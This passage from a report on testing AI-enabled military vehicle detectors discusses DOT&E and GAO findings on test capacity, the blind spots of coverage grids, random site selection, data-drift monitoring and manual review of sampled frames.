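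The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has described similar problems. In *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, Bertuca (2025) reports the office's view that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies including AI. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its March 2026 annual report, the office calls for more people skilled in software integration and data analysis, so that testers can collect and analyze enough data to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also wants better instruments for reconstructing ground truth, and accurate vehicle replicas with realistic camouflage and decoys.

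None of these recommendations deals specifically with seasons or weather. The test office accepts that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. It favors designed experiments and statistical methods that combine data from several independent events. Both would suit a campaign that visits the same few sites over several years, if testers record the software version and conditions for every run.

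The office now has fewer people to check such work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from Congress's audit agency, found that cuts ordered in May 2025 had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Some of the remaining staff took on programs outside their expertise, and staff told the auditors that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. If a program chose a grid that made its detector look better than it is, the office might not have anyone with the time or knowledge to object.

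### Factors that nobody listed

The most serious objection to any coverage score is that the grid contains only the factors somebody thought of. A campaign could test all 162 possible cells without ever filming a mud-brick wall, a new kind of camouflage net or smoke from a burning field. A score of 100 percent might make people less likely to look for factors missing from the grid.

Testers can partly account for unknown factors by choosing new sites at random, because they can come across a factor without knowing about it beforehand. They could divide a map of all the land open to them into small squares and have a computer randomly choose squares and dates. A small team would take a camera and a few vehicles to each chosen square, park the vehicles at surveyed points that the computer also chooses, and record for a day or two.

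Suppose an unlisted feature that defeats the detector is present at 10 percent of places. A campaign at three random sites has a 27 percent chance of including the feature, and revisiting those sites will not help if none of them has it. A campaign at 30 random sites has a 96 percent chance. If the detector passes at all 30, the 3 ÷ *n* rule gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on the share of places where it would fail in similar conditions.

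That bound applies only to the land the computer chose from. Random sites in Kentucky and Bavaria do not represent a country the army has no access to. Random dates will also include few rare storms, so the team would still have to seek those out.

Monitoring the detector in use can reveal factors that were missing everywhere the army could test. The Department of Defense manual requires a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment, and requires test organizations to support the timely detection of data drift, a change in the data the system receives. It also calls for support for reverting to an earlier software version if performance becomes a problem.

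Part of this monitoring can be very simple. A vehicle's computer already has the date, time and position, so it can flag that the vehicle is in the Arctic in April and that this combination of place and month has not been tested. Feature-space distances can add warnings about scenes that look unfamiliar for reasons not among the listed conditions, although they have the blind spots described above.

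Neither check shows whether the detector is missing vehicles, so people also have to look at a random sample of recorded frames, including those in which it reported nothing. If vehicles appear in 2 percent of frames and the detector misses them in a tenth of those, a sample of 3,000 frames would include about 60 with vehicles, six of which the detector missed. At ten seconds a frame, one person could check the sample in a little over eight hours. The frames should come from many days and places, because 3,000 frames from one storm would cover a narrow range of conditions.

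When the reviewers find a cause that is not in the grid, testers can add it as a factor and search old recordings for more examples. The coverage score will then fall because the grid has grown, even though the army knows more about its detector. A program manager who has to keep the score above a fixed target would have a reason to leave the new factor out.
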